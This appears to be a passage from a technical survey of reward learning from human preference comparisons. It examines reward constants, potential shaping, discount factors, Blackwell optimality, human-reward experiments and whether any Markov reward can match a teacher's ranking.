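*DERAIL* (2020), a set of small diagnostic tasks for reward learning and imitation learning, includes two tasks that isolate this problem. In both, the agent can move back and forth between two states until time runs out, or move to a third state that ends the episode. Every reward is +1 in the first task and −1 in the second, so the agent should keep going in the first and stop in the second. An algorithm biased towards stopping will do well on the second task and fail the first. If the teacher compared equally long segments that stop before the episode ends, every pair would tie in both tasks, so the comparisons wouldn't distinguish one task from the other.

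A learning program has to fix some constant, often as a by-product of another design decision. Shifting the rewards to average zero, as Christiano and colleagues do, could set every reward in the grid world to 0 and make the agent indifferent between reaching the goal and wandering. Knox and colleagues note that other systems limit the range of the model's outputs or penalise large parameters. These methods also fix a constant, but the papers that use them don't discuss what this assumes about the teacher's goal.

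Adding a constant to the reward at every step is different from adding one to the return of a whole episode. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) points out that adding the same constant to the return of every complete sequence can't change the optimal policy. The agent receives that constant once whatever it does.

One remedy is to make every episode the same length, so that each trajectory collects the constant equally often. Christiano and colleagues removed all variable-length episodes from their experiments. Some of their simulated robotics tasks originally ended when the robot fell over, and they replaced this ending with a penalty that the agent had to learn. In the Atari games, they hid lost lives and the ends of games from the agent, so that it experienced play as one continuous episode. They said they did this because endings reveal information about the task, which would have made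 it harder to test learning from preferences alone. Knox and colleagues suspect that fixed-length episodes are so common partly because of the unknown constant, since the partial return model does badly when episodes vary in length.

However, fixing the episode length can change the task. If a robot must keep acting after it delivers its parcel, someone has to decide what it should do for the rest of the episode and how much that matters. Knox and colleagues therefore ask researchers who fix the length to explain how this affects which policies are optimal.

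Their own remedy is to treat the end of a task as a state that the agent never leaves, with a reward fixed at 0. The teacher then also compares segments that continue past the end. In the grid world, one three-step segment might reach the goal on its first step and stay there, while another wanders for all three steps. Without discounting, these have partial returns of −1 and −3 under the true reward, but +1 and +3 under the shifted one. Preferring the segment that reaches the goal therefore rules out the shifted reward.

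The unknown constant helps to explain why the partial return model failed in the delivery game without the data collected to help it. Removing only the pairs with segments that ended early left it with a policy that scored −12.7, on a scale where random driving scores 0 and optimal driving scores 1. The regret model scored 0.999 on the same data. It isn't vulnerable to the constant, because any shift that changes which actions are optimal also changes their regret. In simulations of 100 random delivery tasks, leaving out the early endings again harmed only the partial return model.

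Knox and colleagues call their remedy imperfect because it adds an assumption that isn't in the comparisons, namely that the time after a task is worth nothing. People may not agree with that. For example, a teacher may value finishing a delivery early if that frees the van for another one. Skalse and colleagues make the same assumption when they define terminal states as those that the agent never leaves and that always give a reward of 0.

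One could avoid this assumption by also learning a reward for the end state. The task would then be endless, and adding a constant to every reward would be harmless again. But the agent's learning algorithm would have to value the end state at its learned reward divided by $1-\gamma$. Algorithms normally value it at 0, which would make the constant matter again.

### Different rankings with the same optimal policy

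The constant is one change to the rewards that can alter the ranking of segments without altering the optimal policy. Potential shaping, which adds $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward for each step, is another. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that potential shaping never changes which policies are optimal. They also proved that, without further assumptions about the environment, any other kind of change apart from rescaling can lead to a suboptimal policy.

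Designers use shaping to speed up learning, by giving an agent extra reward for approaching its goal. It matters here because it affects segments and endless trajectories differently. Over $n$ steps from $s_0$ to $s_n$, the added terms nearly all cancel, and the partial return changes by

$$\gamma^n\Phi(s_n) - \Phi(s_0).$$

The term $-\Phi(s_0)$ is the same for all segments that start in the same state. The end term, $\gamma^n\Phi(s_n)$, depends on where the segment stops, so it can change the ranking. If $\gamma < 1$ and $\Phi$ is bounded, the end term shrinks to zero as $n$ grows, so it adds nothing to the return of an endless trajectory.

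Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, uses an example to show how large the effect can be. From a start state with potential 0, one action gives a reward of 0 and leads to a state with potential 1,000, while another gives a reward of 100 and leads to a state with potential 10. After shaping, the rewards are $1000\gamma$ and $100 + 10\gamma$. If the task ends there, the agent wrongly chooses the first action whenever $\gamma$ is above 10/99. At $\gamma = 0.9$, the shaped rewards are 900 and 109.

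Now suppose the task continues and the agent stays in the state it has reached, with a true reward of 0 per step. Shaping subtracts 100 per step in the state with potential 1,000 and 1 per step in the other. The endless returns are still 0 and 100, as before shaping. But the shaped reward ranks the wrong opening higher for segments of up to 21 steps. From 22 steps on, the end term is small enough for the shaped and true rankings to agree.

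A reward model can therefore disagree with the teacher on every one of a large set of comparisons between short segments and still lead to the right policy. One example is the mistake of treating advantages as rewards, which turned out to be fairly harmless. Knox and colleagues show that the optimal advantage function is the true reward after shaping, with each state's optimal value as its potential.

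For tasks that do end, Grześ's solution is to make the end term zero by setting the potential to zero at whichever state a trajectory stops in, even if that state has a different potential when the agent passes through it. Leaving out the shaping reward on the last step, as Grześ had earlier suggested, isn't enough, because the potentials of the states just before the end can then cause the same problem. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which concerns learning a reward from an expert's behaviour, also requires the potential after the final step to be zero in its definition of shaping for tasks of fixed length.

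The same solution doesn't work for a clip from the middle of a task. The task continues after the clip stops, and the state at the end of one clip may be in the middle of another. Comparisons of segments therefore distinguish between rewards that are equivalent for the agent. If a teacher compared all finite segments with Bradley–Terry errors, unlimited data would determine the reward for every possible transition exactly, according to Theorem 3.8 of Skalse and colleagues. Shaping, shifting or rescaling the reward would be detectable, even when it didn't change the agent's best policy.

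### From openings to endless trajectories

Agreement on segments might still be sufficient. A trajectory's *opening* of length $n$ is its first $n$ steps. As $n$ grows, the opening's return approaches the return of the whole trajectory. So if the reward model and the teacher agree about all pairs of equally long openings from the same start, it seems they should agree about endless trajectories too.

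Ranked segments nearly settle behaviour over an endless horizon. Suppose one path gives a single reward on the first step and nothing afterwards, while another gives nothing on the first step and a reward of 1 on every later step. Let $\gamma = 0.5$. The single reward is 1 under the reward model and 1.1 under the teacher's reward function. All other rewards are the same under both.

| Steps | Lump sum (reward model) | Lump sum (teacher) | Stream (both) |
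|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.1 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 1 | 1.1 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 1 | 1.1 | 0.998 |
| Endless | 1 | 1.1 | 1 |

The teacher and the reward model both rank the lump sum higher at every finite length. But over an endless horizon the reward model gives both paths the same return, so an agent that maximises learned return may take either path, even though the teacher still prefers the lump sum.

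A strict inequality can become an equality in the limit. Skalse and colleagues overlook this in an appendix remark, where they say that one endless trajectory ranks no higher than another exactly when infinitely many of its openings rank no higher than the other's. The "if" part is right, but the "only if" part can fail when the two trajectories tie. Under the reward model above, every opening of the lump sum ranks higher than the matching opening of the stream, but the full trajectories tie.

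Agreement on finite segments implies a weaker result for endless paths. If the reward model gives path A a strictly higher return than path B, then beyond some length, A's opening segments also have strictly higher learned returns than B's. Since the teacher agrees with the model on finite segments, it also ranks those segments of A higher, so in the limit it ranks A at least as high as B.

This is enough whenever the learned reward has a single best trajectory, because the teacher must rank that trajectory at least as high as every other. If several tie for first place, at least one of them is a favourite of the teacher. If the teacher strictly prefers its top-ranked trajectory to one of the model's best, then by the same argument in reverse, the top-ranked trajectory has at least as high a learned return, so it is also one of the model's best. If the teacher has no such strict preference,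 the model's best trajectory is itself a favourite. The agent can therefore go wrong only by choosing badly among trajectories that tie.

Two options that tie under the reward model may still differ greatly in value to the teacher. If the teacher valued the lump sum at 100 instead of 1.1, the rankings of equally long openings would not change, but an agent that chose the stream would lose 99.

Comparing all segments, including those from the middle of a trajectory, reveals the disagreement in this example, because one step from the middle of the stream is worth 1, which ties with the lump sum under the reward model but not for the teacher. In other cases it doesn't help. Let $\gamma = 0.6$, so that the stream has an endless return of 1.5, and let the lump sum be worth 1.5 under the reward model and 1.55 for the teacher. Finite runs of 1s from the middle of the stream are worth 1, 1.6, 1.96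 and so on, and the openings of the stream are all worth less than 1.5. No finite segment of the stream is worth between 1.5 and 1.55 inclusive, so the model and the teacher rank all finite segments alike. The two endless trajectories still tie under the model, while the teacher prefers the lump sum. The possible loss is much smaller here, because the rankings of finite segments agree only if the teacher values the lump sum at less than 1.6.

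Exact ties like these should be rare in a learned reward. Near-ties are a bigger practical concern because real clips have a maximum length. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the stream has a return of 99. Suppose the reward model values the lump sum at 98.9 and the teacher values it at 200. The agent will choose the stream and lose more than half of the return the teacher assigns to the lump sum. Comparing segments of these two paths would reveal the error only if the teacher saw a run of 1s whose partial return exceeds 98.9, which takes 449 steps. The Atari clips in Christiano and colleagues' experiments, which used the same discount factor, lasted 25 steps.

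## Which discount factor the teacher's ranking implies

So far the agent has discounted rewards exactly as the teacher does, but in practice a designer usually sets the agent's discount factor without consulting the teacher.

Suppose an agent can choose between a reward of 1 now and a reward of 10 after 50 steps, and the reward model has learned both numbers correctly. A teacher who doesn't discount prefers the 10. An agent with $\gamma = 0.96$ values the delayed reward at $10 \times 0.96^{50}$, or about 1.30, so it waits. An agent with $\gamma = 0.95$ values it at about 0.77, so it takes the 1. The two options are equal at $\gamma \approx 0.955$, where $10\gamma^{50} = 1$.

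This doesn't contradict the proof that a matching ranking is enough, because with $\gamma = 0.95$ the model no longer ranks these two trajectories as the teacher does. This happens even though all its rewards are correct.

A wrong reward can make up for a wrong discount factor. If the model gave the delayed reward as 14 instead of 10, the agent with $\gamma = 0.95$ would value it at 1.08 and wait. But the correction works only for that delay. If the same reward came one step later, the agent would value it at 13.3 and turn down 12 now to get it. The teacher would rather have the 12, because the delayed reward is really 10.

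### What comparisons reveal about the discount factor

Comparisons of single steps carry no information about $\gamma$. The discounted partial return of a segment is $\sum_t \gamma^t r_t$, and in a one-step segment the only weight is $\gamma^0 = 1$. Teachers with discount factors of 0, 0.95 and 1 therefore give the same answers and make mistakes equally often. Knox and colleagues conclude that even unlimited one-step comparisons can't determine the optimal policy when teachers judge by partial return and the discount factor is unknown. They point out that the best-known applications, which train language models, use segments of one step. (Rankings by regret don't have this problem.)

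Comparisons of longer segments can reveal the teacher's discount factor $\gamma$, though many may be needed. Suppose a good step is worth 2 more than an ordinary one, which one-step comparisons can establish if the teacher follows the Bradley–Terry formula. The teacher then compares a segment that starts with the good step and a segment that ends with it, where all other steps are ordinary. With two-step segments, the scores differ by $2(1-\gamma)$, so the teacher picks the earlier good step 52.5% of the time if $\gamma = 0.95$ and 52.0% of the time if $\gamma = 0.96$. Separating those rates by two standard errors takes about 40,000 comparisons. With 21-step segments, the rates are 78.3% and 75.3%, and about 800 comparisons are enough.

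A teacher who never makes mistakes reveals $\gamma$ only through choices that trade the size of a reward against its delay. If that teacher prefers a reward of 5 after four steps to 4 now, but prefers 4 now to 5 after five steps, then $\gamma$ lies between 0.946 and 0.956. This range doesn't determine whether the teacher would wait 50 steps for the reward of 10. The calculation also assumes that the learner knows the ratio of the two rewards, which it may have to infer from the same comparisons.

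### Teachers with no single discount factor

Some teachers have no fixed $\gamma$. Knox and colleagues note that people don't typically discount by a constant factor per step, except perhaps when trained to, as in some financial work. A popular alternative is hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward's weight after $t$ steps is $1/(1+kt)$.

With $k = 0.2$, a reward of 10 after 50 steps is worth 0.91, so the teacher takes an immediate reward of 1 instead. But if both rewards are delayed by another 50 steps, the smaller is worth 0.09 and the larger 0.48, so the teacher prefers to wait for the larger one. A fixed discount factor can't produce this reversal, because the delay multiplies both values by $\gamma^{50}$. The discount factor the learner infers therefore depends on how far away the rewards are when the teacher compares them.

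Such reversals need not be irrational. *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning* (Pitis, 2019) starts from axioms of rational choice and derives a discount factor that can vary with the state and action. The factor can exceed 1 at some steps, provided that the agent discounts in the long run.

For example, suppose a robot can reach a loading bay by lift, which takes a minute, or by road, which takes an hour. Each route counts as one step and earns nothing itself. At the bay the robot then earns either 10 or 0. A teacher who discounts by the clock might multiply later rewards by 0.9 after the lift and by 0.5 after the road. Consider two lotteries:

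- an even chance of "lift, then 10" and "road, then 0", worth 4.5 to the teacher;
- an even chance of "lift, then 0" and "road, then 10", worth 2.5.

The teacher prefers the first lottery. With a fixed discount factor, any Markov reward gives the two lotteries the same expected return, because each route and each ending has the same probability in both.

An agent with a fixed discount factor can still behave as this teacher wants. Pitis shows that some reward with a fixed $\gamma$ below 1 reproduces the true value of the optimal policy, though it may give worse policies the wrong values. In the example, $\gamma = 0.9$ works if the road has a reward of −4. If the robot goes on to earn the 10, the two routes are then worth 9 and 5, which are the correct values. But taking the road and earning nothing is worth −4 instead of 0. This error matters only if the designer needs the whole ranking rather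 than just the best policy.

### Teachers who do not discount

A teacher who doesn't discount can compare trajectories by their total reward, as long as the totals are finite. Over an infinite horizon, they often aren't. A robot that scans one parcel per step and a robot that scans two both have an infinite total, although the second is doing better. If the rewards alternate between 1 and −1, the running total never converges.

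One solution is to compare the *average reward* per step,

$$g^\pi(s) = \lim_{T\to\infty} \frac{1}{T+1}\, \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T} r_t\Big],$$

where the agent starts in state $s$ and follows policy $\pi$. The two robots now score 1 and 2. But the average ignores everything that happens in a finite time. If all other rewards are zero, receiving 1 now and receiving 10 after 50 steps both have an average of 0, so this criterion can't express the preference of the undiscounted teacher in the first example.

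Two policies with the same average reward can still differ in *bias*, which is the expected sum of the differences between each reward and the policy's average, $\mathbb{E}[\sum_t (r_t - g^\pi)]$, when that sum converges. A policy is bias-optimal if it has the highest bias among the policies with the highest average reward. In the example, waiting has a bias of 10 and the alternative has a bias of 1, so the agent should wait.

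Average and bias both appear in the discounted return when $\gamma$ is close to 1:

$$v_\gamma^\pi(s) = \frac{g^\pi(s)}{1-\gamma} + h^\pi(s) + \text{terms that vanish as } \gamma \to 1,$$

where $h^\pi$ is the bias. The average comes first because its multiplier grows without limit, and the bias decides between policies with equal averages. Marklund and Van Roy's Alignment Theorem, which lets $\gamma$ tend to 1, ranks lotteries in this way.

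*Blackwell optimality* also depends on the vanishing terms. A policy is Blackwell-optimal if it maximises discounted return for all discount factors below 1 that are close enough to 1. Suppose one path earns a reward of 1 on the first step, another earns 1 on the second step, and neither earns anything else. Both have an average of 0 and a bias of 1, so an undiscounted teacher is indifferent, but a Blackwell-optimal policy takes the earlier reward. This choice is no worse by the teacher's ranking, since every Blackwell-optimal policy is also bias-optimal.

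The mathematician David Blackwell proved in 1962 that such a policy always exists when there are finitely many states and actions. Grand-Clément and Petrik (2023), in *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs*, summarise a proof:

1. For a fixed policy, the values of the states solve a set of linear equations whose coefficients include $\gamma$. Each value is therefore a ratio of two polynomials in $\gamma$.
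2. The difference between two policies' values in a state is also such a ratio. It is either zero for every $\gamma$ or zero at only finitely many points.
3. There are finitely many deterministic policies and states, so there is a last point below 1 at which any two policies change order.
4. A policy that is optimal for some $\gamma$ above that point stays optimal all the way to 1.

Below that point, a higher discount factor isn't always better. Grand-Clément and Petrik give an example in which one action earns 1 immediately, while another earns 0, then 6, then −8. The second action is worth $6\gamma - 8\gamma^2$, which exceeds 1 only when $\gamma$ is between 1/4 and 1/2. An undiscounted teacher prefers the first action, because the second has a total of −2. Agents with $\gamma = 0.2$ and $\gamma = 0.6$ agree with the teacher, but one with $\gamma = 0.4$ doesn't. Grand-Clément and Petrik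 also prove that the best policy can switch back and forth any number of times, at any chosen values of $\gamma$.

Ties can also lead an agent to the wrong action. In the same example, a third action ties with the first at $\gamma = 3/4$, where both are worth exactly 1, and is worth less than 1 elsewhere. The first action is optimal from 1/2 upwards, but an agent with $\gamma = 3/4$ might pick the third. Grand-Clément and Petrik therefore define the *Blackwell discount factor* as the threshold above which every optimal policy is Blackwell-optimal, which in this example is 3/4 rather than 1/2.

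### How close to 1 is close enough

The points where policies change order are roots of polynomials, and number theory limits how close such a root can be to 1. Grand-Clément and Petrik use this to derive the first bound on the Blackwell discount factor that assumes nothing about how the states connect. Suppose there are $n$ states, all probabilities and rewards are fractions with denominator $m$, and no reward has a numerator larger than $r_\infty$ in size. Then any $\gamma$ between $1-\eta$ and 1 is high enough, where

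$$\eta = \frac{1}{2N^{N/2+2}(L+1)^N}, \qquad N = 2n-1, \qquad L = 2n\, r_\infty\, m^{2n}\, 4^n.$$

Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues (2026), in *Sharper bounds on the thresholds for sensitive and Blackwell optimality*, improve this greatly by comparing only policies that differ in a single state, which leads to simpler polynomials. Their result covers two-player games as well as single agents. If rewards are whole numbers between $-W$ and $W$, and all probabilities are multiples of $1/M$, it is enough that

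$$\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma} < \frac{1}{4WM^{n-1}\binom{n+1}{\lfloor (n+1)/2\rfloor}}.$$

The example of the warehouse robot on the icy ramp has four states, rewards of 0 and 1, and probabilities that are multiples of 1/5. The 2023 bound requires $\gamma$ to be within about $10^{-72}$ of 1, which is closer than ordinary computer arithmetic can represent. The 2026 bound requires only $\gamma > 0.9998$, while the true threshold is 5/9 (about 0.56).

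No general bound can be much looser, because some tasks require a discount factor extremely close to 1. In one construction by Allamigeon and colleagues, restated here in terms of rewards, an agent can stay put for a reward of 0 or take a reward of −1 for a small chance of reaching a state that gives 1 per step forever. With ten states and a 1/10 chance of passing each link in the chain, each attempt has a one-in-a-billion chance of success. The Blackwell-optimal policy is to keep trying, but this has a higher discounted return than staying put only if $\gamma$ is within about a billionth of 1. Many teachers who say they don't discount would probably be unhappy with an agent that followed this policy.

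Choosing a discount factor is easier in a deterministic environment if the teacher cares only about average reward. Allamigeon and colleagues cite a 1996 result that any $\gamma$ above $1 - 1/(8Wn^3)$ is then high enough. The Blackwell threshold can be much closer to 1, even in a deterministic environment. *Thresholds for sensitive optimality and Blackwell optimality in stochastic games* (2025) describes a series of increasingly strict criteria, from average reward and bias up to Blackwell optimality, so a designer can aim for the weakest one that captures the teacher's preferences.

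Suppose a reward model matches the teacher's rewards and the teacher doesn't discount. If $\gamma$ is above the Blackwell threshold, maximising discounted return gives a policy with the highest average reward, and the highest bias among such policies, from every start state.

However, a designer may not be able to calculate a safe value. The bounds depend on known limits on the size and precision of the rewards and probabilities, and no bound is possible without them. For example, if one path earns 1 on the first step and nothing afterwards, while another earns $\varepsilon$ at every step, the second is better only when $\gamma > 1 - \varepsilon$, and $\varepsilon$ can be arbitrarily small. A neural network's outputs usually aren't small whole numbers, and the transition probabilities are often unknown.

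### Part of the goal or part of the algorithm

Whether an agent should aim for such a high discount factor depends on what discounting represents. Changing $\gamma$ changes the goal if $\gamma$ describes a real preference for earlier rewards, as with money that could earn interest, or a risk that rewards will stop. For example, if a robot has a 1% chance of breaking down for good after each step, its expected undiscounted total reward is the same as the expected return of an unbreakable robot with $\gamma = 0.99$. A teacher with no impatience could then rank plans as if discounting.

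Others see discounting as a convenience. *Relating Reinforcement Learning to Dynamic Programming-Based Planning* (2026) calls it "a kind of mathematical hack" and shows that it can make an agent ignore a goal within reach. In its example, the five steps to the goal cost 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and staying at the start costs 1 per step forever. At a discount factor of 0.9, going to the goal costs about 11.4 and staying costs 10, so the agent never leaves. Without discounting, going to the goal costs 15 and staying has infinite cost, so the agent goes to the goal.

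Naik, Shariff and colleagues (2019), in *Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem*, make a more fundamental objection about tasks that never end. An optimal policy is usually defined as one with the highest discounted value in every state. Such a policy exists if the agent can choose its action in each state independently, but a neural network of limited size may not be able to represent it. Among the policies the network can represent, one may have a higher value in some states and another in others, in which case the definition doesn't identify a best policy.

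To choose between them, one has to average their values over states. Naik and colleagues argue that the weights should reflect how often the agent visits each state under the policy in question. But if the agent starts from that distribution, its expected reward is the same at every later step, namely the average reward $\bar r$. The weighted discounted value is therefore

$$\bar r + \gamma \bar r + \gamma^2 \bar r + \cdots = \frac{\bar r}{1-\gamma}.$$

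For any fixed $\gamma$, the policy that maximises this objective also maximises $\bar r$. The choice of $\gamma$ therefore doesn't affect which policy is optimal, and Naik and colleagues conclude that the discount factor should at most be a setting of the algorithm.

The discount factor still affects which policy common algorithms learn, because they choose whichever action has the highest discounted value in the current state. Naik and colleagues give an example where an agent repeatedly chooses between a reward of 1 immediately and a reward of 2 after five steps. If both routes take five steps and the 2 arrives on the last one, the agent chooses the larger reward only when $\gamma$ is above about 0.84. Raising $\gamma$ towards 1 would eventually lead the agent to the larger reward, but Naik and colleagues point out that learning tends to become unstable and that the threshold depends on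 features of the environment that the agent doesn't know. They recommend algorithms that maximise average reward directly.

The weights could instead come from the start states, which would give a well-defined objective for any set of policies. Naik and colleagues reject this because it gives too much importance to the beginning of an agent's life. Yet a teacher who compares trajectories from a known start may well care about the beginning. Average reward also has drawbacks. It is unaffected by any finite delay or loss, and Grand-Clément and Petrik note that a tiny change in a policy can drastically change its average reward, which is a problem for methods that improve a policy in small steps.

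In learning from preferences, the answer to this dispute can depend on the task. If the teacher would rather have a reward of 1 now than 10 after 50 steps, an agent that waits has the wrong goal. If the teacher would wait, a discount factor of 0.95 is a defect of the algorithm, because it makes the agent take the 1. Knox and colleagues see this defect in much current practice, where deep reinforcement learning needs discount factors below the task's true one, but they expect the weakness to be temporary.

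### Agents trained by human reward

Some of the best evidence on how discounting interacts with human feedback predates the 2017 method of learning from clips. In *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, Knox and Stone (2014) studied agents that people trained by pressing one key for reward and another for punishment. A program learned to predict this feedback from the state and action, and the agent used the predictions as its reward. Earlier projects of this kind had used unusually low discount factors, often between 0.7 and 0.9 and in one framework 0, and Knox and Stone wanted to know why that worked.

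Knox and Stone began with recorded feedback from 19 people who had taught a simulated car to climb a hill. The original agent had a discount factor of 0. They kept each person's reward model fixed and trained new agents on it with 15 discount factors from 0 to 1. With $\gamma = 1$, all 19 models led to the worst possible performance, and with $\gamma = 0.99$, 18 did. For every model, the agent with $\gamma = 1$ collected more predicted reward per episode than the agent with $\gamma = 0$, even though it never reached the top.

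Knox and Stone's explanation is that people give more reward than punishment, so there is usually some loop of behaviour with a positive total reward, which they call a *positive circuit*. If a loop earns an average of 0.5 per step, repeating it forever gives a discounted return of 50 at $\gamma = 0.99$. This may be more than the agent can get by reaching the goal, because that ends the episode and the agent receives no further reward.

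The recorded feedback might have suited only the agent that people originally trained, so the next experiment used live training. People recruited online taught a robot to find water in a maze of 30 squares, where the shortest route took 19 moves. Each person trained an agent with a discount factor of 0, 0.7, 0.9, 0.99 or 1 until it had reached the water five times or taken 300 steps. Among the 42 trainers Knox and Stone analysed, success fell as the discount factor rose, and the difference between 0 and 1 was significant (p = 0.0006). Of the 42 learned reward functions, 35 had at least one positive circuit, although many people with high-$\gamma$ agents had switched to giving mostly punishment.

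Knox and Stone then made the task endless by sending the robot back to the start whenever it reached the water. The agent counted the reward that followed as a consequence of reaching the water. With 107 trainers, success no longer depended much on $\gamma$ for values below 1, and the rate of full success was highest at 0.99. People were giving the same kind of feedback, but the agent could now receive more reward after reaching the goal.

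The high discount factor also changed what the agents learned. When Knox and Stone blocked the best route to the water for successfully trained agents, 9 of the 19 trained with $\gamma = 0.99$ found another way, compared with 1 of 14 with $\gamma = 0.9$ and none with a lower factor. An agent that looks only at immediate reward can learn which moves the trainer approves of, but not that the goal is to reach the water. This resembles the mistake of treating advantages as rewards, which also gives the right behaviour until the environment changes.

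These were small tasks in which the agent could keep its plan almost perfectly up to date. When Knox and Stone used an algorithm that mainly updated nearby states, as many practical algorithms do, the median number of steps before the agent first reached the water in the endless version rose from 70 to 250. They therefore recommended low discount factors for the applications of the time, and endless tasks with high discount factors for research.

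Later work on comparisons found that the unknown constant can also make the rewards too positive in tasks that end. The choice of discount factor has had less attention. Knox and colleagues suspect that it is best to use the teacher's discount factor both to fit the reward and to train the agent, but they call this advice speculative and say the subject still lacks a rigorous treatment.

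## Whether any reward can rank as the teacher does

A guarantee about matching rankings is useful only if some reward can match the teacher's ranking. The teacher who discounts by the clock had no matching reward when the discount factor was fixed, but had one when the factor could vary from step to step. Some other teachers have no matching Markov reward even with a varying factor, and the simplest example has only one state.

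Suppose a robot can move left (L) or right (R), both actions return it to the same state, and the teacher likes variety. Among two-step segments, the teacher ranks LR above LL, and RL above RR. A matching reward would have to satisfy

$$r(L) + \gamma r(R) > r(L) + \gamma r(L) \quad\text{and}\quad r(R) + \gamma r(L) > r(R) + \gamma r(R).$$

Ranking LR above LL requires R to earn more than L, and ranking RL above RR requires the reverse. This holds for any positive $\gamma$, including 1, and at $\gamma = 0$ both pairs tie. Varying the discount factor with the action doesn't help, because the two segments in each pair start with the same action.

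A learning program will still produce a reward model. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the best fit to these two comparisons gives L and R the same reward. Every trajectory then ties, so the agent may repeat L for ever, with no variety.

### Tasks without a reward

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, studied the problem for finite environments. They consider three kinds of task that a teacher might have in mind:

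- *A set of acceptable policies*: the acceptable policies must all be optimal, and all other policies must be worse.
- *A policy ordering*: a ranking, possibly partial, of the deterministic policies.
- *A trajectory ordering*: a ranking, possibly partial, of the trajectories of some fixed length.

A reward function expresses a task if the returns from the start state satisfy all these constraints. For each kind, Abel and colleagues prove that some tasks in some environments have no Markov reward. Their proof uses an example similar to the variety one, with two states and a teacher who wants a different action in each. Changing the discount factor or how the states connect doesn't make the two-state task expressible. A more familiar case is a robot on a grid that should always move in the same direction, whichever direction it picks.

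(In a recent restatement, Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, say that every finite environment has an inexpressible set of acceptable policies. That is too strong. With one state and two actions, there are only two deterministic policies that ignore the past, and a reward can make either or both of them optimal.)

Abel and colleagues also give an algorithm that finds a matching reward or establishes that none exists. A trajectory's return is a weighted sum of unknown rewards, with powers of $\gamma$ as the weights, so each strict preference becomes a linear inequality. The algorithm looks for rewards that satisfy all the inequalities by the largest possible margin $\varepsilon$. For the variety teacher, it needs

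$$\gamma\,[r(R) - r(L)] \ge \varepsilon \quad\text{and}\quad \gamma\,[r(L) - r(R)] \ge \varepsilon.$$

Adding these gives $0 \ge 2\varepsilon$, so no positive margin is possible and no reward exists. For policies, the weights are the expected discounted numbers of visits to each state and action. The running time grows only polynomially with the length of the task's description, but that description can be long, since a full ranking with ten states and three actions covers 59,049 policies. If the reward may take only a few values, such as 0 and 1, the problem becomes NP-hard, so no efficient method is known.

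Abel and colleagues drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each experimental setting, mostly with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the sets had no matching reward, and the proportion without one rose as the acceptable policies became less alike. People's goals probably don't resemble random sets of policies, so these proportions don't estimate how often a real teacher's goal has no matching reward.

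As with the teacher who discounts by the clock, a reward can make the teacher's preferred policy optimal without reproducing the whole ranking. If that policy is deterministic and depends only on the current state, a reward of 1 for each action it would take and 0 for any other makes it optimal. But this reward may contradict the teacher's ranking of other behaviour, so a program that fits a reward to the teacher's comparisons may never learn it.

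### What a teacher must be like

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, give exact conditions for a reward to exist. The teacher compares lotteries over finite histories. Write $t \cdot h$ for the history that begins with transition $t$ and continues with $h$. The teacher satisfies five axioms exactly when there are a reward $r(t)$ and a discount factor $\gamma(t)$ between 0 and 1 for each transition, such that the teacher always prefers the lottery with the higher expected value of

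$$u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h).$$

Four of the axioms are the conditions of expected utility theory, and each rules out some teachers:

- *Completeness* excludes a teacher who has no view about some pairs, which differs from finding them equally good. Christiano and colleagues let people decline a comparison, but their reward model ranked those clips anyway.
- *Transitivity* excludes a teacher who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A.
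- *Independence* excludes many teachers who set a limit on risk. Suppose a teacher wants as many deliveries as possible, provided the chance of damage is at most 10%. A careful plan with 6 deliveries and a 5% chance of damage beats a reckless one with 10 deliveries and a 15% chance. But if a coin toss may cancel either plan, the chances fall to 2.5% and 7.5%, and the teacher now prefers the reckless plan.
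- *Continuity* excludes a teacher who would accept no chance of disaster, however small, in return for any ordinary benefit.

*Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) shows how to represent a teacher who puts safety first in this way. The reward becomes a pair of numbers, and the agent compares the second numbers only when the first are equal. No single-number reward can reproduce such a ranking of all lotteries. In any one task of fixed length, though, a large enough penalty for disaster still leads to the right policy, because there are finitely many deterministic policies and so a smallest nonzero gap between their chances of disaster. No finite penalty is large enough for every task.

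The fifth axiom, temporal $\gamma$-indifference, concerns time. In terms of utilities, it requires

$$u(t \cdot A) - u(t \cdot B) = \gamma(t)\,[u(A) - u(B)]$$

for any two lotteries $A$ and $B$. Putting the same step before both can weaken the teacher's preference between them, or remove it, but can't reverse it. This excludes the variety teacher, who prefers R to L after a step to the left and L to R after a step to the right.

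*Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, 2022) uses a similar axiom, memorylessness, under which the past never affects how the teacher compares possible futures. Expected utility theory assigns a number to each trajectory even without this axiom, but the numbers for overlapping trajectories may be unrelated. Adding memorylessness means that a trajectory's number can be calculated from two numbers for each transition, a reward and a multiplier for everything that follows. An ordinary discounted return is the special case in which the multiplier is the same for every transition.

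### Preferences that change along the way

A teacher whose ranking no reward matches may still have a preferred policy. Colaço Carr and colleagues looked for conditions that guarantee an optimal policy exists in finite-horizon tasks, meaning one that is the best available from every history that can arise. They found that a complete and transitive ranking of lotteries isn't enough.

This version of their counterexample adds lights and buttons to make it concrete. A light starts green. The agent twice chooses whether to press a button, and after each choice the light turns green or red with equal probability. The teacher wants as many presses as possible if a lottery makes it certain that the agent didn't press at first and the light then stayed green, and as few as possible for every other lottery.

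At the start, the light might still turn red, so the best plan is never to press. But if the agent waits and the light does stay green, the teacher wants a press on the second turn. An optimal policy would have to press in that situation to be best from there, and not press to be best from the start. So no policy is optimal, although the teacher can rank every pair of lotteries. (Never pressing would be optimal if one asked only for the best plan from the start.)

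Adding *consistency*, a weaker form of independence, prevents this. Under consistency, mixing both lotteries with a third may turn a strict preference into a tie, but it can't reverse the preference or break a tie. Colaço Carr and colleagues prove that a complete, transitive and consistent ranking always has a deterministic optimal policy, though the policy may need to depend on the past.

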